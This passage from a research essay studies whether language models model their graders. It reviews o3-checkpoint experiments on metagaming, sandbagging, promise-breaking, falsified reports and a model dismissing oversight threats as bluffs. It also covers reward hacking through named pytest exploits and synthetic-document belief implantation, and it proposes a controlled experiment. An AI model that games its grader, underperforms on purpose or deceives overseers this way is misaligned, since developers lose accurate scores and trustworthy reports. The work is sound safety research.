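The skeptic also objects that the definition of metagaming refers to the "narrative of the scenario," and a prompt doesn't always settle what that includes. Suppose two researchers send a model the same coding task. One regards the grading as an obvious part of the task, and the other thinks the model should not think about it. The same sentence about hidden tests would be metagaming only for the second researcher. The model can only find out which researcher it is dealing with by thinking about the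 researcher's intentions, which are also outside the scenario.

One published transcript illustrates the problem. It comes from a set of questions that test what models know about their own situation. The question shows the model a text and asks whether the text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior." The late o3 checkpoint reasons at length about where the question came from, then answers incorrectly. But the question is about the purpose of a text, and it is hard to answer without considering why someone would ask it.

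Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede that the concept of metagaming needs a better definition, and they never claimed that such reasoning shows bad intentions. They describe it as useful for many purposes and say that it "does not in itself cause harm." They also looked for the openly malicious persona that some other studies have found in models trained on narrow misbehavior, and did not find it. They reply to the skeptic that in the clearer examples, the model reasons about monitoring and reward even though the task doesn't mention either. Their definition excludes cases in which the scenario itself supplies all the information about feedback and oversight.

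The skeptic is probably right that one cannot infer a motive from this reasoning, but evaluator modeling, as defined here, requires no particular motive. If, as the skeptic suggests, a capable model naturally works out who will score its text and what that scorer will reward, then it has a representation of its grader. The skeptic's explanation also makes it harder to assume that a stronger policy in a gold-reward-model experiment would not reason about its grader.

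How often models reason about their graders depends heavily on the setting. The o3 checkpoints reportedly showed almost no reasoning about oversight on very simple coding tasks or in single-turn chat, which is the format of most gold-reward-model experiments. In samples of real use of other models, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These are minimum figures, because their method could confirm only metagaming that a model had written out and an automated filter had flagged. They still fit the view that models think about graders mostly on tasks that look like they will be graded.

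### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

When a model writes about its grader and then acts accordingly, the written reasoning may still not have caused the action. A late o3 checkpoint often considers several incompatible ideas about what is being tested, returns to some of them and then acts. A reader can find a passage that fits the action, but often could also have found one that fits the opposite action. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reasons for the misaligned actions in their examples cannot be read directly from the text.

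One of their tests asks the model to fill in a private survey about the powers it would like to have, then give a copy to a safety board that may refuse them. Over training, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight and what the test might reward, but the share of samples in which it gave the board false answers rose and fell and ended close to where it began. This is further evidence that the added reasoning did not control what the model told the board, although its effects could have cancelled out.

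In the other tests, too, metagaming and the misaligned action often occurred separately. In the log test, the late checkpoint took the misaligned action in 95.2% of samples and wrote about graders or oversight in 54.9%, so at least 40.3% contained the action without detected metagaming. In the sandbagging test, the released o3 showed metagaming in 54.5% of samples and underperformed in 10.8%, so at least 43.7% contained metagaming without underperformance. Writing about the grader was neither necessary nor sufficient for the action, though it could still have made the action more or less likely.

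There is some evidence that models' reasoning about evaluation affects their behavior. Earlier work on the released o3, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite, found that the model's statements about being tested causally influenced how often it misbehaved. But this finding concerns the effect of a model believing it is being tested. Evaluator modeling also requires that behavior follow the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, which can be mistaken. For example, a model may correctly recognize an alignment test but behave worse as a result because it wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience to every instruction.

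Testing whether behavior follows such beliefs requires changing them, as Højmark and colleagues did with checkpoints from the same o3 run.

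## How can researchers change what a model believes about its grader?

The simplest way is to tell the model in the prompt who will judge its answer or what the judge rewards, then compare its answer with one it writes without that information. A more laborious way is to train the model on documents about the grader, so that it already has the belief when given an ordinary task. Both methods vary the information the model has about its grader, which a gold-reward-model experiment keeps constant. The difficulty is making sure that the model believes what the researchers intended, and that no other change explains its behavior.

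### Naming the judge

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, tested whether models write differently when they know which model will judge them. For each question, the answering model wrote one answer knowing the judge's identity and one without knowing it. The judge then chose between the two. For every pairing of answering model and judge, the researchers calculated a win–lose ratio:

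$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{wins for answers written with the judge's identity}}{\text{wins for answers written without it}}.$$

Most of the ratios were above 1, so knowing the judge usually helped. Most models gained a lot when the judge was Llama and less when it was DeepSeek. When DeepSeek was both writer and judge, knowing this made its answers less successful, with a ratio of 0.63.

The experiment did not train the answering models, so they could not have learned the judge's preferences by reinforcement during it. Any advantage they got from a name must have come from prior knowledge or assumptions about the named model. Another of the experiments suggests that such knowledge comes from training data. Choi and colleagues asked models to identify which family of models had written a text. The models were right 33.8% of the time when the model that wrote the text was released before their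 own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it was released later.

The individual ratios are not very reliable, because Choi and colleagues used samples of only 100 items. If there were no ties, a ratio of 0.63 corresponds to about 39 wins and 61 losses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A ratio of 1.2 corresponds to 55 wins and 45 losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The general tendency across pairings is therefore the real evidence, but some of it could be due to the wording of the prompt, since Choi and colleagues used essentially one template.

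Choi and colleagues interpret the result as reward hacking, but their only measure of quality was the judge's choice. The answers written for a known judge may have been better rather than just more appealing to that judge. In a companion experiment, one model explained a math problem to another, and the accuracy of weaker readers rose by up to 10% when the explaining model knew which model would read its explanation, so adapting to a reader can make a text more useful.

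As a further control, researchers could tell the answering model the wrong name for its judge, because mentioning any judge might make a model write more carefully. If a model wrote one answer for Llama and another for Claude, and Llama preferred the answer meant for Llama, researchers could conclude that the model had adapted to that particular judge.

### Stating what earns reward

A model told only the judge's name must work out what the judge likes. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, an online post from 2026, describes a test that gives the model this information directly. The prompt tells the model what to output and hints that an odd number would earn reward. The gaming rate is the share of replies that follow the hint when there is an incentive to do so. The post compares an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training with the released o3.

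The wording of the instruction strongly affected the gaming rate, but under every wording the late checkpoint gamed more than the early one or the released model. When the hint's label was changed from "reward" to "score" or "grade," the model produced the number increasingly often as training went on. It did not produce the number when the label was "cost" or "loss," which suggests that it does not follow the hint merely because it stands out. The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it step by step in its reasoning.

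Changing the label comes close to testing dependence, because the output changes with what the number appears to be worth. Results from threats of oversight are harder to interpret. In one version, researchers told the model in the prompt that a certain percentage of responses must be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model gamed somewhat less, but still did so when a check was almost certain. In another, they told it that a person would read the reasoning behind any response that violated the instructions. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, and in its reasoning it often dismissed the threat as a bluff: "they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review."

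A model might follow the hint despite the threat because it doesn't care whether anyone catches it, or because it cares but doesn't believe the threat. The gaming rate can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers controlled what the prompt said but not whether the model believed it. The post acknowledges that one can't write that an odd number will lead to shutdown and assume that the model acts as if this were true.

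Commenters on the post disagreed about what the gaming implies about the model's motives. One argued that a model with long-term plans would avoid such an obvious trap, so a model that falls for it probably pursues only the immediate reward. Someone replied that this checkpoint had not been trained to appear aligned and had little reason to expect consequences for revealing its misbehavior. Evaluator modeling is compatible with either motive.

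### When the model takes the prompt for a test

Højmark and colleagues tried a more controlled version of the prompt method. They gave models short Python tasks and told them that the grader rewards one coding style while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They then swapped the two preferences and measured how much the code changed. The pairs of styles were list comprehensions (which build a list in a single expression) or loops, double or single quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops at them. None of these choices makes a solution more correct, so the model has little reason to favor one except that somebody prefers it.

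The method detected grader-following in both o3 checkpoints. It also gave the correct result in a test with a known answer. When the researchers instructed a model to please one party above all else, its code followed that party's preference. But the size of the effect did not reliably measure how strongly a model is inclined to follow its grader. Models frequently ignored the statement unless a further instruction told them to reason about the parties' preferences. The o3 checkpoints responded most when the statement was in the user's message, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 responded most when it was in the developer's. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would make its inclination to follow its grader look weaker than it was.

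A more basic problem is that an explicit conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test. In one transcript, the model decides to do what users want because it expects graders to reward that choice. In another, it decides that the grader's stated preference is a trap and sides with OpenAI's leadership. In both cases the model is reasoning about who is really scoring it, but it would count as resisting the grader. A model that is good enough at modeling its evaluator can therefore get the same score as one that doesn't model its evaluator. Such clear cases were rare. More often, the model considered so many possibilities about the test that no single one explained its code.

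When Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in the prompt, the late checkpoint followed the grader no more than the early one did, and in many comparisons less. When they instilled the preferences through training, the late checkpoint followed the grader more. They treat the discrepancy as a failure of the prompt method, partly because they expected reinforcement learning to make models more interested in graders. That expectation is weak support because it is the hypothesis under test. They also documented suspicion of tests and poor instruction-following, which are better reasons to distrust the prompt results because both would reduce the late checkpoint's measured effect. Still, both methods passed a check with a known answer, so the different trends they produced leave some doubt about each.

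### Teaching a belief through documents

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers invent a fact about the grader, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and train the model under study to predict their text, as in pretraining. They then give the model an ordinary task, without mentioning the grader in the prompt, and see whether it acts on the fact.

Højmark and colleagues started each set of documents from a several-paragraph description of an imaginary world. A language model extracted individual facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, totaling roughly 10 million tokens. One is a programming screencast script that includes the claim that solutions using list comprehensions pass 96% of code-quality checks in OpenAI's training environments. The documents describe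 what a party rewards but never show an AI acting on it. If they did, the model could copy the behavior without holding any belief about a grader.

The technique had already produced a model that exploits what it believes about reward models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that it had learned about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

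Reinforcement alone cannot easily explain this result. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies began exploiting a flaw only after earning reward from it hundreds of times. The model in the 2025 study had earned no reward from the errors it was not trained to exploit, so it must have been using what it had learned about reward models. But the researchers had deliberately trained it to exploit other errors of the same kind. Their result shows that a model can apply a general habit of pleasing reward models to new information about them, but not whether ordinary reinforcement learning creates that habit.

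Researchers need a way to instill beliefs in a model without also teaching it what to do with them. It is unclear whether document training instills real beliefs. *Believe it or not* (Slocum et al., 2025), which Højmark and colleagues cite, found that facts implanted this way affect related tasks, survive adversarial questioning and have internal representations close to those of real facts. But a model can recall a fact when asked and still fail to use it in its work. Højmark and colleagues had this problem early on and changed the training recipe to make the implanted facts come to mind more readily.

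### Why one belief is ambiguous

If a model learns from documents that its grader rewards list comprehensions and then starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have inferred that users want comprehensions, since a grader presumably rewards what users like. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that thousands of documents about comprehensions may simply have made them more salient to the model.

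The inference from one party's preferences to another's was common. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European Union regulation requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would want to comply with the regulation, so it used them. Its code changed about as much whichever party the documents were about, so the researchers could not tell from the size of the change whom the model was trying to please.

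The solution was to teach the model about two parties who want opposite things. The researchers finetune two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that another party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. Let $R$ be the rate at which a copy's outputs show $f$. Subtracting the second copy's rate from the first copy's gives the measure, which the researchers call the contrastive gap:

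$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences more than the other party's. Both copies of the model read a similar amount about the same features, so extra attention to comprehensions should affect them equally. The model also can't easily infer that users share the grader's taste, because half of its documents say they don't.

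Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, where $\mathrm{logit}\,R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$:

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Percentage points can understate an effect on behavior that almost always or almost never occurs. Rises from 50% to 58% and from 2% to 10% are both 8 points, but the first changes the log-odds by 0.3 and the second by 1.7. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

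A simple model clarifies what the gap measures. Let $b$ be the log-odds of $f$ after training on the documents, apart from any effect of the parties' preferences. Suppose that the grader's preference moves the log-odds by $g$ in the preferred direction, and the other party's preference moves them by $d$. The two copies then have log-odds of $b + g - d$ and $b - g + d$, so

$$\Delta_f = 2(g - d).$$

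The term $b$ cancels, along with anything the documents do equally to both copies, leaving the difference between two influences. If the model gives equal weight to its grader's and its users' preferences, the gap is zero even though its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader, so a gap of zero is not evidence against evaluator modeling. A clearly positive gap is evidence for it, provided that the model does not actively avoid what the other party prefers.

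### How much a promise depended on the grader

The promise-breaking result for the late o3 checkpoint is an example of this design. The feature $f$ is completing the task even when that breaks an explicit promise, and the other party is OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues ran the same experiment on an early checkpoint from the same training run.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
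|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

At the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise are about 6.7 to 1 in one copy and 1 to 10 in the other. Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplies the odds by almost 70, compared with about 2 at the early checkpoint.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer than it was before document training. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of which grader the documents described. In the late checkpoint, documents describing a grader that rewards completion left the rate close to its original level, and only the opposite documents lowered it. This may be because the late checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewards finished tasks.

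Each rate comes from about 300 samples of a single finetuned copy. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 9 to 23 points for the early gap and 73 to 83 for the late one, so it doesn't explain the difference between the checkpoints. Variation between training runs could widen these ranges. When the researchers repeated one coding-style experiment five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by at most 4 points. They call this a lower bound on the variation between runs, since the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

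In another test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Changing its beliefs about the grader again made a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

### Does the trend extend beyond honesty?

Højmark and colleagues also measured the three coding styles at four checkpoints of the o3 run. They paired the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law, and paired these three parties with one another as controls. Six pairings, three styles and two directions required 36 finetuned copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor rose between the early and late checkpoints in all three grader pairings. The estimated probability of a rise was more than 99.9% in each. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

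The results behind the average varied considerably across tasks. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on the code from the promise test. On a set of coding problems that involved ethical dilemmas, the probability that the model's preference for the grader over users had increased was only 17%. On ordinary programming exercises, evidence of an increase was weak in every grader pairing.

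The gap might grow only because the late checkpoint remembers the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the implanted preferences about equally well, but the later ones mentioned them more often while working. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model's written reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew in all three grader pairings. This check relies on little data, because on the ten evaluations they added to their original four, it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples.

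The gap is also harder to interpret because, while working on tasks, the models mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than those of users, leadership or the EU, which they almost never mentioned. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotes, does not recall that leadership prefers double quotes, and uses single quotes. This behavior depends on a belief about the grader, so it supports evaluator modeling, but it is weaker evidence that the model weighed the grader against its developers and chose the grader. An example from the promise test comes closer to showing such a choice. The model recalls leadership's view on broken commitments, predicts that the grader would fail an honest reply, and breaks its promise.

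### Checking the method on models with known targets

Researchers have no independent measure of how strongly an o3 checkpoint aims to please its grader, so Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, using tasks that did not involve the coding styles. On short Python tasks, the contrastive gap favored the intended party every time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users on list comprehensions was 81 points.

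On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the version's gaps did move toward users. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing a result that did not match the known answer. With an unfamiliar model, they could not have told that the measurement identified the wrong party.

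The researchers used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for a test that did not depend on training they had done themselves. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, for passing coding tests, and both had learned to tamper with the tests. The average gap in the grader's favor on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi. The documents never mentioned test tampering, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why Redwood's gpt-oss-120b changed its coding style to suit a grader.

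Kimi's smaller rise matches Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less strongly. But the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. If the measurement is right, the two models also show that reward hacking and evaluator modeling are only loosely connected. Both had learned to cheat on tests, but their behavior depended on beliefs about the grader to very different degrees.

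### Where the measurements are weak

An implanted belief affects behavior only if the model recalls it during the task. In the promise test, Kimi mentioned the relevant preferences in only about 1% of samples when the documents concerned error handling, and it almost never wrote error-catching code. A small gap here might mean that the model doesn't care about its grader, or that it did not use the documents in its decision. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, so they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

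The two sets of documents can also differ unintentionally. The researchers matched them in length, number, tone and structure, but a claim that a grader checks quotation marks may be more believable than a claim that OpenAI's executives care about them. This could inflate the grader's apparent influence at every checkpoint, but it would not explain an increase over training unless the difference in believability also increased. When the researchers had an early and a late checkpoint rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings to documents about every party. They regard this as weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much the model absorbed from it.

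Finetuning on documents may also change the disposition that researchers want to measure. On a separate test, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known targets acted on their target's wishes in 67–72% of trials before this training and in 37–46% afterward. They still clearly favored their target over other parties, so the training did not erase the disposition, but it evidently weakened it. If it weakens the disposition more in some models than in others, comparisons between models become less reliable.

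A model can also doubt what it learned from document training. The researchers used automated graders to scan about 80,000 outputs for doubts about the implanted facts, then reviewed the most suspicious ones by hand. They found one case, in which a reward-hacking model wondered whether the information about grading might be a red herring. The scan could only find doubts that a model wrote down. A future model might recognize that someone had altered its beliefs, and document training would then have the same weakness as a prompt.

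The evidence for growth during training comes from a single reinforcement-learning run of an OpenAI model, before safety training. The document experiments on other models compare versions before and after deliberate finetuning, and nearly all the tasks involve writing code.

These studies also don't measure how true quality changes as optimization against a proxy increases, which is what gold-reward-model experiments were designed to measure. Choi and colleagues do not optimize the answering model. Højmark and colleagues follow a model through training, but they have no gold score or KL distance for its checkpoints, and they chose coding styles that don't affect correctness, so a model could adopt the grader's style every time without its code getting worse. Breaking a promise does have a downside, but the reward for it exists only in invented documents, and no proxy scores the model's choice.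 Researchers can therefore use these experiments to detect whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about a grader, but not to measure how much quality is lost as a result or determine whether this dependence would change the shape of a gold-score curve. Answering those questions would require changing a policy's beliefs within a gold-reward-model experiment.

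## What altered gold-reward-model experiment would test evaluator modeling?

The experiment would give a policy information about its grader, optimize the policy against that grader, and score the results against a ground truth that wording cannot affect. A study from September 2026 comes close, but it gave its policies only true information about the grader's flaws, so a policy that acted on a belief about its grader would look much like one that had picked up a useful hint. The missing step is to give some policies false information and see whether they act on that too.

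### The nearest published experiments

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models of 7B to 14B parameters on hard programming problems. Most of the reward came from a "leaky" evaluator, an ordinary run of the Python testing tool pytest, which loads whatever files the policy submits. A program can pass it without solving the problem in three known ways: by ending the test process with a success code before any test fails, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by adding a configuration file that reports failures as passes. A strict evaluator, used only for auditing, blocks all three by calling the program's function in an isolated process and comparing the returned values as text.

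In one set of runs, the system prompt told the policy that it was in training and described the three exploits. Five versions of the prompt ranged from a request to use the exploits to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. Under every version, the leaky pass rate rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. The prompts that prohibited hacking delayed it and made it modestly rarer.

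In another set, the policies learned about the exploits from about 49,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention hacking. All four policies again learned to hack, though they favored different exploits. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained policies without the documents. They gave these policies' passing programs to other models as reference material, and the other models copied almost no hacks. When the programs came from policies that had read the documents, one model copied hacks in up to 85% of its submissions. The policies trained without the documents had therefore probably hacked very little.

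These results show that information about a grader's flaws can matter a great deal, but they don't show how. A policy that has read about an exit command is more likely to write one, and reinforcement can then make the command more common even if the policy has no beliefs about its grader.

Other studies measure correctness independently of the grader and use policies that have no specific information about their graders. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5B policy on competition mathematics against reward models that score each step of a solution. With one reward model, the score rose above 0.8 while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With another, the policy ended up producing only a statement that it would solve the problem step by step, a single sentence that contains no mistake and received full marks.

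Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the first policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. Rewording can show what affects the grader's scores, but not whether the policy chose that style because of a belief about the grader.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used program execution as the truth for best-of-n. Language-model judges scored programs without running them. As n rose from 2 to 32, the true score of the weaker judge's choices on one benchmark fell from 84% to 73% of what perfect selection would have achieved. The researchers also had a model revise its programs four times to raise the judge's score, which it was shown each time, but the judge's score fell. By contrast, the judge's score for the most overrated of 32 honest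 programs for the same problem exceeded that program's true score by an average of 0.53.

Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the pressure on judges comes from selection, not persuasion. However, they found the most overrated programs using the true scores, which are not available to best-of-n selection. The 0.53 therefore measures how much overrating a set of honest samples contains, and a judge choosing by its own score would usually pick a less overrated program. Four revisions by an untrained model are also weak evidence of what a policy could do after hundreds of training steps.

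In a simpler programming language, the same researchers wrote a search program that detected when they had retrained the grader and then switched to kinds of program the new version had not yet learned about. The search program models its grader only because the researchers built that model into it.

### The truth and the proxy

No published study has run the experiment proposed here. The policy receives a programming problem and writes a program with a short note explaining it. The true score is the share of hidden tests that the program passes in an isolated process, and the note does not affect it. The tests need to be hidden because Hu and colleagues included the test cases in their prompts, and even under their strict evaluator, most of the Qwen policies' passes came from programs that simply returned the expected outputs.

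A stronger judge would be less suitable as the ground truth because a policy can fool both it and the training judge at once, as the Llama policy did. This weakness remains in the careful version of the approach that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, in which a training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the policy's responses every 20 training steps. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove a divergence between the two judges' score curves.

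The proxy reads the program and the note but does not run the program. Researchers train it on execution results, then plant flaws in it. Whenever the note has one of two arbitrary features, such as a reference to an invented coding standard, the proxy gives a fixed score higher than any honest answer can get, so the policy can score well without writing a working program. Two similar features do not affect the score and serve as controls.

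| Feature of the note | Does the proxy overrate it? | In the true documents | In the false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | The grader rewards it | The grader ignores it |
| B | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| C | No | The grader ignores it | The grader rewards it |
| D | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Before optimization, researchers train one copy of the policy on the true documents, another on the false ones, and a third on neutral documents that mention A and C equally often but contain nothing about graders. As in the contrastive experiments of Højmark and colleagues, the true and false documents describe users as having the opposite preference to the grader's and never show an AI acting on either. Researchers assign the four features to the letters at random in each repetition, so the policy's existing bias toward a feature does not favor one hypothesis.

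The experiment needs policies of several sizes, each with and without written reasoning, and the proxy must not see the reasoning. Three sizes, two reasoning settings and three sets of documents give 18 starting policies. Best-of-n requires only sampling from each policy, while reinforcement learning, with ten runs per policy, requires 180 training runs. KL distance is harder to compare for policies that reason, because the probability of an answer depends on all the reasoning that could have led to it. Researchers can compute the distance for reasoning and answer together, but this is at least as large as the distance for the answer alone, so they should compare reasoning policies only with one another by KL distance.

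*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used two controls worth copying. The first was to train policies in a version of each environment without the loophole, which shows how much honest improvement is possible. The second was to simulate monitors, which penalize suspected hacking, by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because their errors followed no pattern that a policy could learn. A gold-reward-model experiment could include a proxy that overrates outputs at random, as often as the planted flaws would, to measure how much errors that no policy can exploit reduce true quality.

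### What to measure

The first measurement is whether a policy uses a described flaw before the proxy has ever rewarded it. Researchers sample from each copy before any optimization, count how often the notes contain A and C, and calculate

$$\Delta = \big[\mathrm{logit}\,P_{\text{true}}(A) - \mathrm{logit}\,P_{\text{true}}(C)\big] - \big[\mathrm{logit}\,P_{\text{false}}(A) - \mathrm{logit}\,P_{\text{false}}(C)\big],$$

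where $P_{\text{true}}$ and $P_{\text{false}}$ are the rates in the copies that read the true and false documents. If each copy uses the feature it believes the grader rewards in 20% of notes and the other in 2%, Δ is about 5. If both copies merely use A and C more because they have read about them, Δ is zero. A positive value at this stage cannot come from reinforcement by this proxy, since the proxy has not yet scored anything.

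The next measurement reverses the policy's belief about the grader after reinforcement learning. Researchers take a policy that has learned to use A in nearly every note, train one copy on the true documents and another on the false ones, and calculate Δ again. If the policy uses A only out of habit, both copies would keep using it, but if it models its grader, the copy trained on the false documents should shift from A to C. Repeating the test with policies that read only neutral documents before reinforcement learning would show whether reinforcement learning made behavior more dependent on beliefs about the grader, even without a prior description of the grader.

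Finally, researchers test whether a policy can predict the proxy's verdicts. They show it two outputs whose programs pass the same share of hidden tests but whose notes differ, and ask which one the grader will score higher. They swap the order of the outputs half the time. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 55% would be about three standard errors above chance. On pairs comparing A with C, a policy that absorbed the false documents should do worse than chance. On pairs comparing B with D, no policy should beat chance at first, since no document mentions either. If accuracy on the B and D pairs rises during training, the policy has learned something about the grader that it can use to make predictions.

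The questions should concern someone else's work, because a policy's answers about its own behavior can be a poor guide to what it knows. After reinforcement learning, one of Hu and colleagues' Qwen policies still identified the exploits as reward hacks when asked about them in general. When asked about using one itself, it more often described the exploit as a way to prevent reward hacking.

### What the two explanations predict

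In the table, "search" means that selection or reinforcement finds flaws when outputs happen to trigger them. The other column assumes that the policy believes its documents and acts on them.

| Observation | Search alone | Evaluator modeling |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance at which the true score peaks | Depends on how often the starting policy uses A and B; much the same for true and false documents | Smaller with true documents than with neutral or false ones |
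| Effect of policy size | Little, if the starting rates of A and B are equal | The true documents move the peak further in larger policies, if these draw better inferences from them |
| Time to first exploit | Later for rarer features; no consistent difference between A and B | A in the first batch; B no sooner than in an uninformed policy |
| After researchers switch to a proxy that overrates C instead of A, and teach the policy this | A continues until training on the new scores weakens it | A falls and C rises before the new proxy has scored anything |

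Search could produce the same results in the first three rows if the documents made A more common for some other reason. Researchers therefore need another starting policy, finetuned to use A as often as the informed policy but told nothing about a grader. If both policies produce the same curve, the starting rate of A is enough to explain it. Researchers would then have to change the informed policy's belief about the grader to find out whether its use of A depends on that belief.

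### What a rare flaw costs

How often a policy initially exploits a flaw determines how soon optimization can find the flaw and how much KL distance exploiting it takes. Suppose the starting policy uses feature A in one note in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 samples then has about a 1% chance of containing A, and 60,000 samples, the maximum in the original experiment, would have a 45% chance. In reinforcement learning with 256 samples per step, A would appear about once every 390 steps. The policies that Lyu and colleagues trained needed hundreds of rewarded examples before a pattern took hold.

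KL distance reflects this rarity. The cheapest way to raise a feature's share of outputs from $q$ to $s$ is to make every output that has the feature more probable by the same factor and every other output less probable by the same factor. The distance is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = s\ln\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-q}.$$

If the feature becomes certain, $s$ is 1 and the distance is $\ln(1/q)$.

| Starting rate of the feature | Chance of at least one in 1,000 samples | Nats to reach half of outputs | Nats to reach all outputs |
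|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% | 0.5 | 2.3 |

A policy that has read about A and already uses it in a tenth of its notes therefore needs to change by only 2.3 nats, instead of 11.5, to use it every time. The rest of the change happened while the policy was learning from the documents, before the researchers started measuring. In an ordinary model, it could have happened during pretraining.

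### What this means for KL limits

A developer might run a gold-reward-model experiment, find where the true score peaks, and stop optimizing later policies at that KL distance. A small invented case shows how this can fail. Suppose a policy writes a working program 30% of the time, and feature A appears in a share $q$ of its notes, independently of whether the program works. The proxy recognizes working programs perfectly but always prefers a note with A. With best-of-n, the share of chosen programs that work is

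$$G(n) = (1-q)^n\,\big(1 - 0.7^n\big) + \big(1 - (1-q)^n\big)\times 0.3.$$

The first term covers sets of draws without A, where one working program is enough. The second covers sets with A, where the proxy score doesn't depend on whether the program works.

When $q$ is one in 100,000, the true score peaks at 30 draws, or 2.4 nats, and 99.98% of the chosen programs work. When $q$ is one in ten, it peaks at 5 draws, or 0.8 nats, with 61% working. If the developer used the first policy's 30-draw limit for the second, only 33% of the second policy's chosen programs would work, hardly more than with no optimization. Both policies would be at the same KL distance and have the same proxy.

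The KL distance at the peak therefore applies to another policy only if that policy starts out exploiting the proxy's flaws about as often. This may not hold between generations of models, because a newer policy may have learned more about what graders tend to reward. A habit with the same starting rate would cause the same failure, so evaluator modeling isn't required. But evaluator modeling could raise the starting rates for many flaws at once, including ones the policy has never exploited before.

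Developers can check the starting rate of a known flaw, although a small sample gives limited reassurance. If none of 1,000 outputs shows the flaw, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, making the flaw certain would take only 5.8 nats. Developers can't count flaws that nobody has identified, so they would need to measure true quality again for each new starting policy.

### Is planted knowledge too artificial?

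A policy trained on thousands of invented documents may behave differently from one that learned about graders in the ordinary way. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a reason for this concern. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then endorsed this view when answering direct questions, in related tasks and in debates, and it approved more of its own hacks.

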